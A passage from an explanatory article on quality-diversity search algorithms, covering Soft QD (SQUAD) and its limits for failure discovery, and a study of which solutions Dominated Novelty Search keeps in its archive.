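Two failures with identical measures count as one, and the count rises gradually to two as their measures move apart. The approximation undercounts larger groups. Three identical failures would total 3 − 3 = 0, although together they cover as much as one. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis point out that this part of the error shrinks as the solutions spread out.

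SQUAD was tested on a mathematical function and two image-making tasks, not on finding failures. On the function, the best grid-based methods did slightly better than SQUAD when there were four measures. With 16, SQUAD had the highest average scores, though its lead in QD-score over one of those methods was not statistically significant. In reproducing a picture with coloured circles, SQUAD's solutions had an average quality of 83.4, compared with 74.8 for the grid-based CMA-MAEGA, and coverage was nearly the same (5.7% and 5.9%).

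Zhao and colleagues suggest that Soft QD might let Q-DEG use all of the network's activity instead of reducing it to two dimensions. But SQUAD needs to calculate how a slight change to a solution changes its objective value and measures. Q-DEG's failure rate comes from four attempts that each succeed or fail, so a slight change to a scene often has no effect on the rate and sometimes makes it jump by 25 percentage points. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis leave such problems to future work.

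Even a version that worked for robots would keep most of the conventions from level design. A person or a network would still have to supply the measures. Regions of equal size in the space would still have equal weight, and two faults with identical measures would still count as one.

### Which solutions stay in the archive

When an archive has no cells, a solution can be removed long after it enters. In Dominated Novelty Search, a recent algorithm without cells, each solution's rank depends on its average distance from the three nearest solutions that score at least as well. Every generation, the algorithm ranks old and new solutions together and keeps as many of the highest-ranked as fit in the archive. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) studied which solutions enter the archive and which are still there 1,000 generations later.

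The study was motivated by failure discovery, where a search could save simulations if it could predict which parents would produce lasting additions to the archive. However, the experiments used standard movement benchmarks (a jointed arm in a flat world, a simulated four-legged "ant", and a two-legged walker), and none of the solutions was a failure of a system under test.

In all three tasks, offspring from short family lines were more likely to enter the archive, while those from long lines were more likely to stay. Favouring parents from long lines, as this pattern suggests, did not clearly improve the search when Calamita and colleagues tried it on the ant. The QD-score was 3.13 million, compared with 3.16 million when every parent had the same chance of being chosen, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Favouring parents from short lines made no clear difference either.

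They also tried favouring parents with high objective values. A moderate preference made no difference, but a strong one cut the QD-score by 44% in an archive with room for 1,024 solutions and by 64% in one with room for 4,096. The loss came from reduced variety, as the best solution was about as good as before. For now, choosing parents at random seems hard to improve on, at least for this algorithm and these tasks.

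Losing a solution would matter more in a search for failures. If the ant already has a faster way to reach a place, a slower one nearby is usually redundant. But a mild failure next to a severe one may have a different cause, and fixing the severe failure would then leave the mild one in place.
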